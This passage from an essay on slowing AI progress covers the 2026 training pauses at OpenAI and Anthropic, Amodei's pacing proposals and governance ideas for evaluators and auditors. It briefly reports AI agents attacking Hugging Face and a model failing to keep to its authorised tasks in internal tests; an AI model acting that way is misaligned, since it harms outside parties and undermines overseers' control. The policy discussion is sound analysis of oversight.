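Economic figures do not yet suggest change too fast for most people to adapt to. American growth has averaged roughly 2% a year for 150 years, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* found no visible effect of AI on economic totals as of April 2026. AI may be spreading slowly, or this may be the start of what economists call a productivity J-curve, in which companies first spend time and money reorganising themselves around a new technology and see the benefits only later. Both would look the same at this stage.

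### Whether anyone can slow it down

People would have more time to adapt if they could slow AI progress. Vinge thought competition would make this impossible. The first real test of his view came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after a series of security incidents involving their AI agents.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks, and the company delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September, *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because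 the model had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to a Reuters summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

Anthropic's pauses were narrower. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks.

These decisions show that the companies can stop, even when stopping costs them money and may help a rival. But most of the pauses were short. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by only about 8% in two weeks. Each company also decided for itself what to pause and when to resume.

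Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued on 12 September that the industry needed something more lasting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right".

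Others disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. President Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. In early October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

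Accepting evaluators is the easiest of Amodei's steps because a company can do it without giving its rivals an advantage. Evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves, and a company can still keep the public from seeing much of what they learn, as Anthropic did after METR's study.

Coordination is harder, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. If every company followed that rule, none would pause in a close race. A company might agree to slow down if it could be sure the others were slowing down too, so Chan and colleagues want governments to develop ways of checking.

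Chan and colleagues also suggest limits on how much AI's abilities may increase in a given period, and plans for pausing particular work in a data centre. Governments could require companies to report how much of their research AI does, to find out when such measures are needed. They could also require outside auditors to work inside the companies, much as the American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants. AI could help officials work faster, but Chan and colleagues think governments have to prepare most of this before an intelligence explosion begins, because legal safeguards can take years to set up.

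The events of summer 2026 give some idea of how quickly people respond without such preparations. OpenAI announced its first pause about five weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. That delay is tolerable at the present speed of AI research, but if research ran ten times as fast, five weeks would contain almost a year of progress at today's pace.
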